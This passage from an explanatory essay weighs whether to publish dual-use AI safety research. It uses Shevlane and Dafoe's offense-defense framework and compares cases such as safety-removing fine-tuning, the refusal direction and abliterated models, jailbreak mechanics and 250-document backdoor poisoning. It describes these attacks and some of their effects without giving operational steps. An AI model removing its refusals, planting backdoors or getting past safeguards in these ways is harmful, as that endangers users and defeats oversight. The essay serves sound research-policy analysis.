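Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, also wrote about capabilities rather than misuse. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supported interpretability research but asked researchers to keep insights private if they could significantly advance what AI can do. He did not think the field was close to such insights, and he thought secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to make a real difference to safety would find major capability improvements first. He proposed that researchers at different organisations share results within a network whose members promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it much more important to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

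There is some evidence for his concern. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines Hungry Hungry Hippos, a new model design that drew on interpretability research. It predicts little effect on the pace of AI but treats the example as a reason to give more weight to the risk of publishing. In the essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford credits close study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models, which he regards as a point in the field's favour.

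In the comments under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), one participant argues that publishing helps safety on balance because so few people work on interpretability, and that there is little evidence it advances capabilities. Another participant applies a version of the symmetry argument to capabilities, replying that people's ability to align a network and their ability to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it.

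Secrecy also makes the tools themselves harder to improve. A commenter under Soares's post compares them to cars and software libraries, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if, within five years, everyone could look inside their own models fairly easily.

### Restricting a paper or restricting the field

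Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques dual-use, meaning that they can be misused. They write that editing a model can insert misinformation as readily as it corrects errors, and that steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it. The claim about editing has good support, but the one about steering is stronger than the evidence, since steering doesn't affect all traits equally and researchers have rarely measured inducing and suppressing behaviour with the same care.

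One survey classifies malicious use as a current risk, giving the example of an attacker who uses a published editing method to insert false knowledge into a deployed model. This attack is realistic only if the attacker can change the model's weights, as with an open-weight model.

Barez and colleagues nevertheless oppose using this risk to justify restricting interpretability research. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness lets other researchers check results and find failures. They also advise researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm warrants it. This is compatible with their support for openness, because researchers can withhold one dangerous analysis without closing the field. They recommend that developers use several independent safeguards of different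 kinds and test them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work.

Sharing a result privately, as Hobbhahn suggests for risky work, could limit misuse of a weakness in a hosted model. This is harder with an open-weight model, because everyone running a copy needs the warning and nobody has a list of them.

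## Weighing defensive value against offensive use

A warning is more useful when the people who receive it can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe include this idea in their framework for deciding whether to publish research that people could misuse, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They ask how much a publication would help attackers, how much it would help defenders, and whether an adequate defence exists. They consider only these effects on security, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing for other reasons, such as scientific progress or public scrutiny of AI companies.

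### Arguments borrowed from software security

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible prose, but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker before telling the public.

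Supporters of full release borrowed from the same field. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could study the threat, and published the code. The team reasoned that attackers could easily build such a model, that knowing about an attack helps people prepare for it, and that secrecy is poor protection. The teams that published the refusal direction and the 250-document poisoning result later gave broadly similar reasons.

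Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often work for ordinary software. A maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker might well have found a disclosed one anyway.

The arguments work less well for locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a large building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, with a system that had no master key. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. Some knowledge hardly helps with defence. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear weapons.

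The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw for all users at once, but a fix for an open-weight model reaches downloaded copies only if the people who hold them install it. Flawed door locks also have to be replaced one by one, but a building's owner wants a better lock, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it won't install the fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to fix than software, although some solution will exist in many cases. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting voices they know. This reason doesn't directly apply to most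 findings about refusal, poisoning and hidden flaws, which concern the models themselves, but it is still difficult to get a fix to everyone who needs it.

### Who gains from a paper

A paper helps attackers only if they can use its findings and wouldn't have learned them anyway. Experts may discover the result for themselves, and people with no technical skill can't apply it. The attackers who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Releasing code extends this zone to people with less skill, and releasing trained weights extends it to people who can't afford to train a model.

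When Arditi and colleagues published the refusal direction, using it roughly required the ability to program and follow a little algebra. Software that automated the method later made it available to people who could do neither. Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that even a publication without code or tools often prompts further work that makes an idea easier to apply. An assessment should therefore include the tools that other people are likely to build, especially if the method is short.

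Defenders might also have learned of a problem without the paper. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, who are often the most likely to make a discovery independently, so publishing may speed up these companies' defences less than it seems. Publishing can help more if it tells smaller developers about a problem they wouldn't have found, or gets more people working on a solution.

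Researchers often say that somebody else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore this when deciding whether to publish, and to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

### The comparison as an inequality

In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and others proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. When the same test is applied to a paper, what it adds is mostly time: attackers get a result earlier than they otherwise would, and so do defenders. Publishing it reduces harm overall if

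r × p × D > a × A

On the left, D is how many months sooner the paper makes a defence available, p is the number of incidents the defence would prevent each month if every copy of the model had it, and r is the share of those incidents that involve copies the defence can reach. On the right, A is how many months early attackers get the result, and a is the number of extra incidents they cause in each of those months.

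The following figures are invented. Suppose a few criminals already exploit a weakness in a model. A paper about it brings a defence forward by 10 months, and the defence could prevent 6 incidents a month. The paper also gives other attackers the method 8 months early, and they cause 3 extra incidents a month. This adds 3 × 8 = 24 incidents.

If the model is hosted, the provider can protect every user, so r is 1 and the defence prevents 1 × 6 × 10 = 60 incidents, while publication adds 24. If the model is open-weight and only a tenth of the incidents involve copies that get the repair, the defence prevents 0.1 × 6 × 10 = 6 incidents, and publication still adds 24. The weakness, the attackers and the delays are the same in both cases, and only r, the reach of the defence, differs. With these figures, publication reduces harm only if r is above 24/60, or 40%.

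The value of A depends on whether a team counts other researchers' papers. Suppose attackers would get the method in 8 months only because another team is about to publish it, and would need 40 months if no researcher published it. Under the rule that Shevlane and Dafoe recommend, A is 40 and publication adds 3 × 40 = 120 incidents. Publication fails the test even for the hosted model, unless the defence would also have taken much longer without any publication. A team that counts only 8 months is right about the effect of its own paper, but if both teams reason this way, neither takes responsibility for the other 32 months.

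Nobody knows the real values for any of the cases. The sum also counts all incidents as equally bad and leaves out the possibility that a repair stops the new attackers before their 8 months are up. It is mainly useful for finding which estimate people disagree about. For example, two people arguing about whether an attack is dangerous may actually disagree about whether anyone can install the repair.

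### The cases compared

| Finding | What attackers gained | What defenders did with it | Who could act | What the teams released | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning removes safety training (2023) | Evidence that it is cheap, plus ways past one provider's filter | OpenAI filtered some training prompts and later retrained gpt-oss to test it | Hosted providers at any time, open-weight developers only before release | Results from some teams, code or data methods from others | Thousands of models retrained to disable safeguards, some before the papers |
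| One direction controls refusal (2024) | Removal without training or harmful answers | Built partial defences | Developers, before release | Method, code and a demonstration | Over 6,000 abliterated models, a few reports of harmful intent |
| How jailbreaks work (2024–2025) | Faster searches against small open models | Built a detector and a partial defence | Hosted providers | Methods, and code from at least one team | Not measured |
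| Defences for open weights fail (2025–2026) | Knowledge of which defences are weak | Improved their tests | Developers, before release | Results and methods; one team withheld its models | Not measured |
| 250 documents plant a backdoor (2025) | A much lower estimate of the effort needed | Estimated how many web pages an attacker must reach and proposed filters | Each developer separately | Full description, no code or data | One campaign that cites the result, no confirmed backdoor |
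| Deliberately misaligned models (2024–2026) | Ways to plant and conceal flaws | Tested auditing tools and used them on Claude Opus 4 | Developers, before release | Models, data and software in several cases | No confirmed attack |

The strength of an attack is a poor guide to whether publishing it was worthwhile. The 2023 study of lapsed web addresses (not in the table) described a practical attack, but publishing it looks like a good decision because the datasets' maintainers could act on it. The backdoor in the 250-document result was nearly harmless, but there was no comparable fix.

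Besides repairing a model, a company can use a finding to decide whether to release it. If the company learns how easily people can remove refusals, it can stop counting on them when it makes that decision. Such a decision protects against every copy that would have existed, so r is 1 even for open weights. The fine-tuning papers have this defensive value, since OpenAI cited one of them when it explained why it tested gpt-oss as an attacker might. Finding the refusal direction added less, because developers could already have learned from fine-tuning that refusals are easy to remove.

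For this reason, the refusal direction has the weakest security case in the table. Attackers could use it immediately, whereas INSEP, the best defence so far, arrived more than two years later. Arditi and colleagues' paper had other benefits, including a large body of research on how refusal works, but under Shevlane and Dafoe's test, that research counts only if it leads to protection.

Research on deliberately misaligned models has a better balance of defensive value to offensive risk. Anthropic has already used auditing agents developed on such models to examine a model before release. An attacker exploiting the same research would need access to a company's training or have to persuade strangers to download a model. But a single undetected backdoor in a widely used model could do enough harm to outweigh the defensive value.

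### How authors decide in practice

Researchers rarely report weighing defensive value against offensive use. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, a review of 54 papers on AI agents for offensive hacking, found that 57% acknowledged dual use but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. The reviewers counted steps such as restricting access to the agent, disclosing a vulnerability, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including generic advice, such as hardening a system, raised the share to 33%. Only four papers explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and explained the decision to go ahead.

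The researchers took much more care to prevent damage during their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described at least one safeguard, such as running the agent on isolated machines or having a person approve its actions. These safeguards don't protect the public, because anyone who downloads the agent can remove them.

In nine of the papers, the researchers got around a language model's safeguards but did not mention telling the provider. This was a missed opportunity, since a warning takes little effort and can protect many people. Three other teams told providers about dangerous capabilities they had observed.

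Only four papers mentioned withholding or restricting code for security reasons, and another 43% didn't mention whether the code was available. Unreleased code is therefore weak evidence of caution, since a team may not have got round to publishing it.

The review covers only what researchers wrote, and some may have warned companies privately. It is also about hacking agents, and alignment and interpretability researchers may behave differently. Several teams that attacked safety training did warn the companies concerned.

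Six major computer security conferences set ethics requirements for 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that don't meet them. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to describe how they reduced possible harms or to list the harms that remain. None of the six requires every paper to discuss dual use. The reviewers expect authors to be able to satisfy most of the rules by documenting risks without reducing them. They want conferences to ask authors directly on what terms they are releasing their work and what defenders can do about it.

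### Between full release and silence

Researchers can release the parts of a project on different terms. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other, one to write jailbreaks and one to resist them. They released the defending model and the training code but withheld the attacking model's weights. They also released an archive of successful attacks that shows each attack's structure but leaves out operational details. Anyone who wants the full archive has to sign an agreement not to misuse it.

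Keeping the attacking model private mainly stops people who couldn't train one themselves. The paper describes the algorithm in full, and the training ran on a single server with eight data-centre chips, so a competent group could probably repeat it. This makes the work easier to replicate but weakens the protection by about as much. A second training run would produce a somewhat different attacker, so other researchers can check the method more easily than the exact results.

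The edited archive lets other researchers study which kinds of attack succeeded, but they can't rerun an attack whose details are missing. Restricted access to the full version solves this for the people who get it, but somebody has to decide who qualifies. A strict gatekeeper may turn away independent researchers or people from little-known institutions. Lax approval, such as Young's automatic approvals, provides only a record of who downloaded the material. An agreement also can't physically stop an approved user from passing the files on.

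Attack data can be essential to a defence. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 successful jailbreaks, had a strong model explain how each one disguised its purpose, and then trained other models on both the jailbreaks and the explanations. In a model with 7 billion weights, this lowered the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests from 66.7% to 6.7%. Training on plain harmful requests instead of jailbreaks left the rate about 14 percentage points higher. The team restricts access to its attack data and to the prompts for its automated attacker, which is reasonable, since both could be used in attacks. However, developers who can't get the data will have trouble reproducing the full benefit.

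Defensive tools sometimes need restrictions too. The Grover team used its detector to filter out the fake articles that were easiest to recognise. The remaining articles were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker can use a public detector to filter articles the same way. Keeping the detector private prevents this, but then other researchers can't measure how often it fails.

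Delaying publication slows replication but doesn't prevent it. A delay works best if a provider can use it to fix the problem, and it accomplishes little if nobody is working on a fix. One critic of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI waited several. He and another master's student at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Two capable students were able to rebuild GPT-2, but most wrongdoers wouldn't have been, and Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to consider the whole population of wrongdoers, not only the most capable.

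Publishing only the result reveals the least but makes the finding hardest to check. An outside team can reduce this problem by repeating the work in private and publishing its verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute did something similar when it contributed a private attack to Che and colleagues' study of tampering. Readers can see how well the attack worked but not how to carry it out. They still have to trust the institute, although that is better than trusting a company's tests of its own product.

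The checklist that Yu and colleagues completed for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, doesn't require authors to release their code, but it does require them to give other researchers some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results.

### Deciding case by case

The AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in 2023 that there is no general answer to whether to publish interpretability work. They worried that publishing could speed up AI capabilities, but their advice also makes sense for misuse. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work to a few trusted people and organisations first. They expected a few publications to account for most of the benefit or harm, so publishing several minor results without trouble is little evidence that a major one will be safe.

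Deciding each case separately is a problem because the people deciding usually want to publish, and they know much more about their own method than about what strangers will build from it. A trusted outsider could correct for some of this, especially one whose career doesn't depend on the paper.

Full openness lets outsiders test safeguards and hold laboratories to account. This is a better argument for it than the claim that attackers already know everything, and it holds whether or not anyone has a patch. Safeguards such as RepNoise and TAR looked much stronger before other teams attacked them, and outsiders need the method, and often the code or weights, to run such tests. If the tests stay private, companies with a product to sell decide what the public learns about its safety. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that openness lets people see what laboratories are working on, which people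 need to know to hold the laboratories to account.

The best argument for restraint is that publication can't be undone, whereas a team that withholds a tool can still release it later. A published tool may also cause more harm each month as models improve, so before releasing it, researchers would have to assess its risk for models that don't exist yet.

The openness argument justifies publishing the fact that a safeguard fails and giving independent researchers enough access to confirm it. It is a much weaker reason for releasing a polished tool that anyone can run, because the tool makes attacks more convenient and adds very little evidence. When researchers can share the evidence without the tool, restricting the tool does little harm to defenders.

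Sometimes a finding can't be separated from the attack it enables. Anyone who understands the refusal direction can write the code to remove it, and the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model, 250, is both the finding and what an attacker would want to know. Stephen Casper, whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. That is sensible when researchers can foresee the risk, but Arditi's team set out to find a refusal circuit and had no way of knowing that the project would end with a method short enough for almost any programmer to copy.
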